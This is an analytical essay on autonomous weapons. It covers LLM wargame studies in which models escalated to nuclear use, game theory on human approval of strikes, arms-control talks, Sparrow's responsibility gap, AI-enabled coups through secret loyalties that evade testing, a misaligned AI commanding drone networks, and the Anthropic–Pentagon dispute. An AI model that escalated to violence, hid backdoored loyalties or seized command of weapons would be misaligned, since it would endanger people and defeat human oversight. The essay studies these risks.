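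Most later studies cite *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), which used five models that are now long out of date. Eight AI agents played nations for 14 simulated days and chose from 27 actions under three different starting conditions (*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, 2025). All five models escalated at first. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, and violent or nuclear actions were rare outliers, though most of the models produced some.

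In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action did not have to match the announced intention. Payne could track the opponent's response to 268 nuclear-level moves, a category that included threats, and the opponent backed down after only 25% of them. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

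Payne's simulation also included accidents, which make it more relevant to the strait. The program occasionally replaced a model's chosen move with a more violent one and told only that model. This happened at least once in 86% of the games. The opponent didn't know the move was accidental, just as Blue didn't know why the other side had swerved. Two such accidents led GPT-5.2 into all-out nuclear war, each time after it had chosen a move that was already extreme.

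GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that only some scenarios had deadlines, and other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. Even so, GPT-5.2 would have seemed restrained if it had been tested only without deadlines.

Later studies have found similar instability. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 76 escalation scenarios to eight models, varying which country was making the decision. The models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers, and most of these were threats. When the researchers asked the same question five times, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

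The language of the prompt can also affect whether a model recommends a nuclear strike. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear power that was already winning against an opponent unable to retaliate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. GPT-5.2 recommended one almost every time in every language. Its rate in Payne's open-ended games was only 17%, but Touchent's prompt presented the crisis as a game, told the model that its leaders expected it to win, and guaranteed that a launch would bring victory.

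Researchers disagree about why models escalate. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suspect that the cause is the training text, since strategists have written far more about threats and resolve than about backing down or accepting defeat. They also stress that such wargames provide data on how models behave, not on how people would behave in a nuclear crisis.

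In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suspect that the escalation comes from how the wargames are designed. In their own wargame, AI players in a border dispute found ways out of the crisis, even when one side had extra tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only after that side was given the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their players could write their own moves instead of picking from a menu, so they don't claim their results are conclusive. They propose a few hundred runs with one model, varying the goal and the menu separately. That experiment would be cheap and should have been done before most of the headlines about AI escalation were written.

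### Whether leaders would still have time

A clash between drones may provoke less retaliation than a clash between crews. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying the expected deaths were not proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He would probably have gone ahead with the strike if the aircraft had carried a crew.

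CNA's *Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics*, a review of past operations, concludes that states may also be more willing to escalate deliberately when none of their own people are at risk. RAND's wargame suggested that uncrewed forces may deter less well than crewed ones. An opponent who expects little reaction to the loss of a drone has less reason to avoid shooting it down.

Automatic replies might restore some of that deterrence, because a machine with a fixed rule will retaliate even when a leader might lose their nerve. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which found that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because they leave humans less control. But the opponent has to know the rule for this to work, and militaries usually keep such rules secret. Threats also can't deter accidents, so Red's drone would have swerved however severe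 Blue's reply was.

The best reason for calm is that leaders, not drones, decide whether to go to war. A different RAND study, for the US Air Force, found that when deterrence fails, a single technology is typically an enabler and not the main cause. It also found that the risk is greatest when several technologies together worsen the classic causes.

One classic cause of escalation is the advantage of striking first. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) expect autonomous weapons to make crises less stable. They quote a Cold War definition from a US congressional office, under which weapons were destabilising if, in a crisis, they gave a state a strong incentive to attack quickly, before it could gather reliable information and weigh its options.

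Two drone swarms could escalate against each other because each has an advantage if it fires first. Suppose each side has 20 drones that can each fire one missile with a 0.7 chance of destroying its target. If one side fires first and its drones divide the targets among themselves, it destroys 14 on average, and the six survivors can destroy only about four in return. Without coordination, the first volley would destroy about ten. In *Artificial intelligence, drone swarming and escalation risks in future warfare*, Johnson worries about this "use-them-or-lose-them" pressure to fire first between nuclear-armed states. Human commanders who approved every shot would feel it too.

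How much time leaders have to decide therefore depends on what they could lose by waiting. Trump had about a day to think in 2019, and no American force was in danger of destruction in the meantime. A leader may believe there are only minutes if the enemy has just fired, the leader's remaining swarms are within its range, and the leader's own records show that the enemy fired first.

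## Why states struggle to keep humans in the loop together

Blue and Red, the two sides in the strait, would probably both be safer if a person on each side approved every shot. Either may still drop the approval step to gain an edge, or because it fears the other side already has. Each government can decide only whether to keep its own humans in the loop, but the result depends on both governments' choices.

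### Two versions of the same choice

Suppose Blue and Red each score 10 points if both keep human approval. For each side that removes approval, both sides lose 2 points, because the risk of accidents and unwanted escalation rises and a war that starts by mistake hurts both. If only one side removes approval, the other falls behind and loses another 5 points. The gain for the side that removes approval alone is the hardest number to guess, so the table shows results for both 4 points and 1 point.

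| Blue | Red | Scores (Blue, Red) if removing alone gains 4 | Scores (Blue, Red) if removing alone gains 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps approval | Keeps approval | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| Removes it | Keeps approval | 12, 3 | 9, 3 |
| Keeps approval | Removes it | 3, 12 | 3, 9 |
| Removes it | Removes it | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |

If the gain is 4, Blue does better by removing approval whatever Red does. It scores 12 instead of 10 if Red keeps approval, and 6 instead of 3 if Red removes it. Red can reason the same way, so both remove approval and score 6, when they could have scored 10 by keeping it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to keep humans in the loop doesn't solve it, because each side gains by breaking the promise even if it is sure the other will keep it.

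If the gain is only 1, Blue's best choice is to do whatever Red does. If Red keeps human approval, Blue scores 10 by keeping it and 9 by removing it, but if Red removes it, Blue scores 6 by removing it and 3 by keeping it. This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them could leave to catch a hare. Mutual restraint can hold here, but it requires a lot of trust, since with these numbers Blue should keep approval only if it is more than 75% sure that Red will.

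There may also be no dilemma. If a state gained 1 point by being the only one to remove approval and lost only 1 by falling behind, Blue should keep approval even if Red removed it, because Blue would score 7 instead of 6. Which situation states face depends on whether the military advantage outweighs the added risk.

### How large the advantage is

Nobody has measured this advantage for a whole military, and it varies greatly between tasks. Skipping approval may save a ship under missile attack, but it gains almost nothing in a long-range strike on a target that planners chose beforehand. The advantage also depends on staffing, since a second operator would have made up the whole loss in the earlier interceptor example. A country with plenty of trained reviewers therefore has less reason to remove approval than one that is short of soldiers.

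A treaty that required human approval for every kind of attack would probably fail first in missile defence. States could more easily agree to keep human approval for attacks that are not urgent, because neither side would give up much.

Some people argue that a rival's progress makes it necessary to remove human approval. They are partly right, because in both versions of the game a state does better to remove approval if its rival already has. Ukraine has the strongest case, since it has fewer soldiers than Russia and its investigators have already found Russian drones that nobody could steer or stop after launch.

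A rival that builds more or better drones has not necessarily removed human approval. Chinese state television's report of one soldier controlling 200 drones, for example, doesn't establish who approves the attacks. In the stag hunt, a false belief that a rival has removed approval can be enough to make both sides remove it. If Blue thinks there is a 30% chance that Red has removed approval, Blue should remove its own, and Red then has a good reason to do the same. Arms companies and generals who exaggerate the other side's capabilities may help cause this.

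The argument also assumes that Blue can only copy Red or fall behind. Blue could instead buy interceptors and jammers, train more reviewers or control some of its drones by fibre-optic cable. A Ukrainian drone that chooses its own targets doesn't shoot down a Russian one. It might weaken the Russian army in other ways, but Ukraine would have to show that it does so better than the same drone with a person approving its targets. If the software often attacks the wrong thing, Red may have no advantage for Blue to match.

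States also have more reason to cheat when they expect a rivalry to be short. Suppose the prisoner's dilemma repeats every year, and Blue will remove human approval as soon as it discovers that Red has. Red gains 2 points a year while it cheats in secret and loses 4 a year once Blue has followed. Red then benefits from cheating only if it can hide it for more than two-thirds of the expected rivalry. It would have to hide it for almost seven years in a ten-year rivalry, but for only four months in a war that both sides expect to last six months.

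### A setting that an inspector cannot see

A state could easily hide that it had taken humans out of the loop, because a change of software settings can remove the approval step without altering anything an outsider can see. This makes the change harder to detect than a missile silo, which a satellite can photograph.

Red could let Blue's inspectors read its drones' software, but the inspectors would still have to check that the drones run that version and that nobody will load another after the inspection. Red would also reveal how its drones recognise targets, which would help Blue deceive them. Governments have begun to rule out such access in advance. Türkiye insisted at the last session of the UN expert talks, on 4 September 2026, that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share source code or training data, according to a UN transcript.

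Rules based on what a weapon is able to do could avoid the problem of the hidden setting. The chair of the expert talks, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, took this approach to the definition, telling the same session, "What matters is what a system is capable of doing." A drone that can select and attack targets by itself would then count as an autonomous weapon even if its owner always required approval. The Pentagon does the opposite and classifies a weapon by its intended use. Defining weapons by capability closes a loophole, but an inspector would still struggle because a computer that can hold a lock on a target may also be able to choose one, as with the V2U. The definition could cover a large share of the drones in Ukraine, and the important question would again be how their owners use them.

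Networks make weapons harder to inspect. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an article on the European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL: Talk!, points out that the machines that find, check and attack a target in a network may change from one strike to the next. An inspector can't always know in advance which combination of machines is the weapon.

States could record every decision and open the relevant records if a dispute arose. Each time a person approved an attack, the software would store the time, the target, the picture the person saw and how long they looked at it. The military would hand over a short digital fingerprint of each day's records, which would reveal nothing about their content. If anyone later changed the records, they would no longer match the fingerprint.

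Inspectors could check a random sample of attack records. Suppose a force made 10,000 attacks, 100 of them without human approval. A random sample of 300 would include at least one of the 100 about 95% of the time. If only ten attacks lacked approval, the sample would include at least one about 26% of the time, but ten attacks in 10,000 are unlikely to decide a war. Getting a complete list of attacks is harder, since a state that cheats would leave some out. Records also can't stop a military from having humans approve every attack for years and then turning off that requirement on the first night of a war.

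States could require every attack drone to carry a radio receiver or a fibre, because a drone with neither can't receive an order to stop. The Molniya drones that Ukrainian investigators examined after the Zaporizhzhia attack would have broken this rule, and the missing antenna was visible in the wreckage. A receiver doesn't prove that anyone is watching, so inspectors could also count people. The unit with 40 drones in the earlier example needed at least three reviewers. If inspectors found only one, that person could not be approving every attack, whatever the software settings were.

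In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for how their warships and aircraft should behave near each other at sea. Each navy could see whether the other's ships stayed clear, so neither had to inspect the other's equipment. Drones could follow similar rules, such as keeping a minimum distance and withdrawing after a first loss. In the strait, withdrawal would have limited the fight to one lost drone.

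These rules are worth having even though they weaken one reason to keep humans in the loop. Suppose each side's removal of human approval creates a risk of half a point under the rules, instead of 2 points. If removing approval alone gains a side 1 point before counting that risk, the side now ends up with 10.5 points, compared with 10 if both keep approval. The stag hunt therefore becomes a prisoner's dilemma. But if both sides remove approval, each ends up with 9 points instead of the 6 it would get without the rules.

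### What governments and campaigners want

Russia's position is the plainest. In the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a United Nations transcript of a September 2026 preparatory meeting, the Russian delegate saw no "convincing arguments" for new restrictions and thought autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. Russia accepts that humans should control these weapons, but wants each state to choose the "specific forms and methods" of control. If each state decides for itself what control means, states have no shared standard for judging whether another has broken the rule.

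The United States also opposes a treaty for now. It favoured non-binding norms at the November conference, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). In 2023 it launched its own model, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states have endorsed, including Israel and Ukraine. The declaration calls for legal reviews, testing, trained personnel, oversight by senior officials and the ability to switch off a system that acts in unintended ways. It doesn't require a person to approve each attack or provide for inspections. China and Russia have not endorsed it. The declaration may make its supporters' weapons safer, but most of those supporters are allies who were unlikely to fight one another anyway.

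China is less favourable to a ban than it sounds. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, it said the weapons it had in mind had features including that nobody could stop them after launch and that they could learn and extend their own abilities. A drone with a working abort button would not fit that description, nor would most drones in use today. In September 2026 China expected "consensus-based negotiations" to produce a mandate that everyone could accept, which left its view of a binding treaty unclear.

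Ukraine endorsed the American declaration and has also tested weapons that choose their own targets, so it has accepted voluntary rules without accepting that a person must approve every attack. A campaigner quoted in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) lists Israel among the opponents of a treaty. Türkiye was more explicit than either, telling the expert talks that their work should not become a basis for a legally binding instrument and that control need not be direct and constant.

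Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) led the push for a treaty. At the September meeting, Austria argued that a clear line would avoid "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". It also complained that a few delegations had forced important deletions from the experts' text at the last minute.

The most detailed proposal comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) would ban autonomous weapons that react to the presence of people or that have people as their target profile. Other autonomous weapons could attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, military radars and warships. This would rule out targets whose status changes with their use, such as a bus that may carry soldiers in the morning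 and schoolchildren in the afternoon.

The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a serious risk of breaking the law, because a soldier may be wounded or surrendering. It also worries that police forces, armed groups and criminals would get hold of such weapons. The proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would not protect the crew of a tank or require a person to approve each attack on one. But it would be easier to verify than a rule requiring human approval. A captured drone with "person" on its list of targets would be strong evidence of a violation, at least if its makers had left the software unencrypted, as they did with the Molniya.

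The coalition Stop Killer Robots also wants a binding treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft, and Stop Killer Robots (2026) put the number at over 70 by the following August. It counts 130 states that support a binding treaty in general and about a dozen that oppose one, but the opponents include some of the states that build and use the most autonomous weapons.

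### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. The members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2023 they told their expert group to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so they did not yet have to agree on whether it would be binding.

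The experts met for 30 days over three years and adopted their report on 4 September 2026. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target, with deadly results, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The chair distinguished a particular formation from a class of targets in almost the same way as the Pentagon, so the tank formation that scattered before the swarm arrived would pose the same problem in the Geneva talks.

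The text on human control has weakened. Many states wanted "meaningful human control", but the December 2025 draft used "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a newsletter from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, describes a consultation at which the chair had asked whether that phrase meant a person could exercise control before the weapon selects a target, with no direct oversight afterwards. The July 2026 draft required "human judgement and control" and listed measures to achieve it. By September the chair and Türkiye were speaking of "control and human judgment". If the new order is deliberate, the text no longer specifies that the control is human.

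Türkiye also stated for the record that one of these measures doesn't rule out autonomous functions within limits a person authorised beforehand. No other delegation asked to speak on this when the chair invited comments. A state could therefore accept the text and still let a swarm choose its own targets inside an approved area.

In November the member states held their review conference, which takes place about every five years, and had to decide what to do with the report. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal grew weaker during the week. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for new international law. Early in the week a clear majority backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, opponents had proposed alternatives to nearly every important word. On Friday the plan became a "framework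 protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions, but Russia reportedly objected to both parts. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

The conference therefore gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument by consensus. States will decide only afterwards whether it is binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass could be half full or half empty. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. There is some reason for optimism, because states with very different interests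 now share a definition to argue about. But Russia and the United States gave up nothing and can block the next step too.

Supporters of a treaty could go to the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons and three voted against, including Russia. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved another by 156 votes to 5, with the United States now also voting against. A majority that large could start treaty talks elsewhere, as supporters of a landmine ban did in the 1990s, but it couldn't make the main military powers join. Russia never joined the landmine treaty, and in 2025 five members on its borders (Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland) moved to leave because they feared a Russian attack. In either version of the game, Blue would respond in much the same way to a rival that had never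 accepted the restraint.

### Blinding lasers and submarines

In 1995, members of the CCW banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before armies had used them widely. The ban has largely held, although it includes no inspections. Armies gave up very little, because a soldier who can aim a laser at an enemy's eyes can usually shoot the enemy instead, and the ban still allows lasers for measuring distance and guiding bombs. States had little to gain by cheating, so the ban didn't need much verification.

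States failed to keep a shared rule on submarine warfare in the Second World War. Under a 1936 agreement, which Germany also joined, a submarine normally had to put a merchant ship's passengers and crew in a place of safety before sinking it. This meant surfacing, where the ship could ram the submarine, fire at it or report its position by radio. On the first day of Britain's war with Germany in 1939, a German submarine sank the liner *Athenia* against orders, killing more than 100 people. The British concluded that Germany had already abandoned the rule, and over the following months it did so step by step. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

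Requiring human approval of every shot resembles the submarine rule in situations where it puts a military at the greatest disadvantage. It adds a slow step to a fast weapon, it can expose the operator, and one misunderstood incident can convince each side that the other has stopped complying. For attacks on fixed targets chosen days ahead, states would give up less, closer to what they gave up with blinding lasers. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people falls in between. Both armies in Ukraine use large numbers of drones against soldiers on foot, so they would give up a real advantage if software became better than pilots at finding those soldiers. A ban would be easier to agree on before that happens, and the new mandate runs until the end of 2028.

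## Responsibility, refusal and power when fewer people take part

A military can use force with fewer people if it no longer needs a person to approve each attack. This matters even if its weapons make fewer mistakes than soldiers do, because the people who take part can be held to account and some of them may refuse. A leader who needs fewer people can also use more force at once.

### Who has to apply the laws of war

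The laws of war place three main duties on people who attack. Distinction means they may target only fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precaution means doing everything feasible to check the target, choosing weapons and timing that spare civilians, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

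Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to check targets. The United States has not joined it, but Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, note that most of its rules on attacks reflect customary law, which binds states even without a treaty.

When a network picks the targets, the commander who releases the weapons is usually the person who decides on the attack. To meet the duty of distinction, the commander needs good reason to believe that the software can tell a tank from a tractor in that place and weather. Proportionality is harder to prepare for, because the military advantage can change during the attack. Destroying a tank may justify some risk to bystanders when the weapons are released, but not if its army surrenders before they strike. Software can count the bystanders, but someone has to decide beforehand the military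 value of each target and when that value expires.

The duty to call off an attack is the hardest to meet with a drone that has no radio. The commander's check before launch becomes less useful the longer such a drone searches.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Killer Robots* (2007), imagines an aircraft controlled by AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. With a human pilot, this would be a war crime and the pilot would stand trial. Sparrow argues that with the machine nobody could fairly take the pilot's place:

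1. People can fight a war justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it.
2. The designers are not responsible if they warned that the machine might attack the wrong targets, because a machine that learns makes choices they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander is not responsible either, because the commander sent the machine out but did not choose the target and could not control the choice.
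4. The machine can't be responsible, because nobody can punish it in any meaningful sense.
5. Nobody else is a plausible candidate, so it is wrong to use such a weapon.

Sparrow compares these machines to child soldiers, who act on their own but are not fully responsible for what they do.

The third step is the weakest. People are often responsible for a risk they took, even if they could not predict the result. Someone who fires a rifle into a wood full of hikers can't predict who will get hurt, but is still to blame if someone does.

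Schmitt and Thurnher's account of autonomous weapons supports a similar reply. They point out that such a system is "never entirely human-free", since someone has to program its limits and an operator has to decide to use it in a particular place. A commander who makes that decision badly can answer for it, as with any other weapon. (They also called a ban premature because no such weapon had left the drawing board. Russia's V2U drone has since made that argument much weaker.)

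A swarm makes both positions harder to apply. Suppose a commander sends 30 drones to destroy rocket launchers in a valley. One drone mislabels an ambulance as a launcher, and two others repeat the label. A program from a different company treats the repeated label as confirmation and assigns four drones to the target. They destroy the ambulance and kill people who have come to help.

If the commander knew that the software had confused ambulances with launchers the week before, releasing the swarm was reckless, so the reply to Sparrow works. If the software company hid bad test results, its managers deserve most of the blame. But if everyone took reasonable care and nobody foresaw how the two programs would interact, no individual is to blame. Sparrow would see a responsibility gap there, while a defender of the weapon could call it an accident, like a bomb that goes astray because a fin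 breaks.

Accidents like the broken fin already happen in war, so deaths for which nobody is guilty aren't unique to autonomous weapons. But networks could make them more common by dividing the work among so many people. Suppose five teams each build one part of the network, and each accepts a 2% chance that its part will cause a wrong attack. An investigator who considers any risk under 5% reasonable would clear all five, even though the combined risk is almost 10%. A military could close much of this gap in responsibility by having one named person test the whole network and accept the combined risk before anyone uses it.

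The gap is wider for criminal responsibility than for moral responsibility. War crimes usually require intent or knowledge, though some courts have accepted recklessness. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can also be guilty of crimes by their subordinates that they should have prevented. But the doctrine requires a subordinate who committed a crime, and a drone can't commit one. Just Security describes a commander whose swarm hunts for scattered tanks, and finds it unclear whether the doctrine could cover the commander if the swarm attacks unlawfully.

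Responsibility can take forms other than criminal punishment. A state owes reparation when its forces break the law, whether or not a court convicts anyone. A military can also discipline an officer for poor judgment without proving a crime. After the ambulance strike, the victims' families might receive compensation and the commander might lose their post without anyone going to prison.

### When nobody can refuse

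Most armies require soldiers to disobey an order that is clearly unlawful, such as an order to shoot prisoners. Refusal also limits what leaders can do to their own people. During the Soviet coup attempt of August 1991, officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Anyone who seizes power today needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check, because a leader whose machines can do those jobs needs only the machines' obedience. A head of state might openly commission armed systems that obey the leader above the law. Someone with access to the software could instead plant a secret loyalty that goes undetected in tests and takes effect later.

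The argument holds only if one person or a small group can decide whose orders the weapons accept, without others noticing or being able to reverse the decision. The automated forces must also be strong enough to succeed before anyone else intervenes. They don't have to be the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions while other units stood aside.

One objection is that soldiers often obey. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead China's 38th Army against the protesters in Beijing. The army's leaders replaced him, and in June the 38th Army entered the city and fired on crowds.

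Automating half of a force can remove most of the protection that refusals provide, as an invented example shows. A leader orders 20 units to occupy the capital, and the plan fails if at least five refuse. If each unit independently has a 10% chance of refusing, the plan fails 4% of the time. If the chance is 30%, it fails 76% of the time. But if the leader replaces ten of the units with drones that always obey, and each remaining unit still has a 30% chance of refusing, the plan fails only 15% of the time.

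Real units watch one another, so their decisions are not independent. Seeing one unit refuse or open fire can encourage others to do the same. The example still supports the conclusions that refusal is a poor safeguard where it is rare and that, where it is common, a leader can overcome it without automating everything.

Another objection is that armies cause coups as well as prevent them. Armed machines that accepted only lawful orders would never mutiny, and they might be less likely than soldiers to fire on protesters. But someone would have to define "lawful" in the software and prevent a later government from changing the definition. Requiring several institutions to approve any change would help. If the president's office alone controlled the software, the president could remove the restriction at any time.

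Keeping a human in the loop doesn't necessarily preserve the check on a leader's power. If one person can approve attacks for 100 drones, a force of 2,000 needs only 20 approvers, and a leader can probably find 20 loyal people. Even approvers not chosen for loyalty may be too hurried or afraid to refuse. Refusal can protect against a coup only if many people keep the power to refuse and don't all depend on the same superior.

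### Whether cheap drones could become weapons of mass destruction

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that an attacker can use far more weapons when the weapons don't need operators. Someone attacking with a million autonomous drones doesn't have to recruit, feed and command a million people, as they would to attack with a million rifles. In the BBC's Reith Lectures of 2021, he estimated that three grams of explosive can kill a person at close range, and that an ordinary shipping container could hold a million small drones armed this way. He concluded that such drones would become cheap weapons of mass destruction. Unlike a nuclear bomb, they could pick out particular kinds of people and leave buildings standing.

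The advantage over piloted drones is mostly speed. If 100 pilots each fly one drone at a time for 20 minutes, they need more than 33 hours to fly 10,000 drones. Autonomous drones could all attack within the first 20 minutes, before a city could organise its defence.

Cost limits terrorists more than states. At an assumed $500 each, 10,000 drones cost $5 million and a million cost $500 million, which many governments could afford. Ukraine's contracts for nearly two million drones in 2024 show that industry can build on this scale.

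Getting the drones to the target is harder. A small drone that flies for 10 to 20 minutes at 15 metres a second covers 9 to 18 km, so the attacker has to bring the containers close to the victims. Ukraine smuggled drones near Russian air bases in Operation Spiderweb, but it used only 117. A much larger attack would need more vehicles, charged batteries and a way to launch the drones without a large crew, and each of these would give the police another chance to discover the plan.

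Defences and shelter affect the number of deaths most. Suppose 10,000 drones are launched, 10% fail, and defenders stop half of the rest, so 4,500 get through. If a third of those each kill someone in the open, 1,500 people die. But three grams of explosive will not breach a solid wall, so if people get indoors and only one drone in 30 kills someone, 150 die. Jamming would do little because the drones need no radio link, but nets and closed windows would help.

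Russell is therefore right that removing the operator removes an important limit on mass killing. Whether an attack would resemble one by a weapon of mass destruction depends on surprise, and a second attack would probably kill fewer people than the first. A state that already controls the streets and uses drones against its own unarmed population would face the fewest of these obstacles.

### If an AI gives the orders

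The risks discussed so far involve a person choosing to misuse the weapons. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes misuse from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. The recognition software in today's attack drones has no goals of its own, so the concern about misalignment applies to a more general AI that plans operations or commands the network.

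Large language models can already give responses that diverge from their trainers' goals, and the risk is greater when they act with little or no supervision. Judge Rita Lin lists both points as undisputed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Such divergence is far less extreme than a model trying to seize a drone fleet.

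For a misaligned AI to misuse a network of weapons, it would need a goal that violence would advance, and either the authority to command the weapons or the ability to steal that authority. The drones would have to accept its orders without requiring a separate code from a person, and the people in charge would have to notice too late or be unable to stop it. An intruder who took over the commanding AI could cause the same harm, and this scenario requires fewer assumptions because the intruder would supply the goal.

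How long the AI or the intruder must keep control depends on the goal. Small drones run out of power within minutes, so holding a country would require people or other machines to recharge, repair and rearm them. A single massacre or an attack that started a war would require none of that. A person who had to approve every attack could prevent either, but not reliably if the same AI supplied the images that person relied on.

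### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude language models, tried to keep its AI out of fully autonomous weapons. It had supplied US defence agencies since 2024. Its terms for the Pentagon allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

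In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The company agreed to remove most of them but kept these two. The weapons restriction made a large difference because Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack, so a fully autonomous weapon that had passed the Pentagon's own review could count as a lawful use.

Anthropic did not object to such weapons in principle. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that they "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's leading AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He had offered to help the Pentagon make these systems more reliable, and accepted that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions.

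Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth saw the restrictions as an attempt to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". At a meeting on 24 February, he gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, shutting it out of defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the Pentagon was treating the company as a danger in one threat and its product as essential in the other.

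Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving those that depended on it six months to phase it out, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Formal designations followed in early March under two laws. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its letter, the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, was still sending Amodei contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

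Michael had given the Pentagon's reasons in a memo two days before. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and accused the company of seeking "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later traced this to a meeting in December 2025 at which, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If that is accurate, the Pentagon had reason to object, since a crew under missile attack can't wait for a company's approval. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage terms.

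### Two courts and two designations

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because each designation had its own route of appeal. In San Francisco, Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures that month and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company a fair hearing. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are hard to inspect. It was also discussing how to work with Anthropic on a newer model, Mythos. Lin found those discussions hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage.

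On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models" shutting down and causing military operations to fail. The law in this case covers anyone who might manipulate a product so that it stops working. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority held that no bad motive was necessary, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered deliberate subversion, not a contractor who openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes.

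The rulings are legally compatible because the San Francisco case concerned a narrower definition. Lin's order set aside the first designation and blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with the company. The second designation still keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain.

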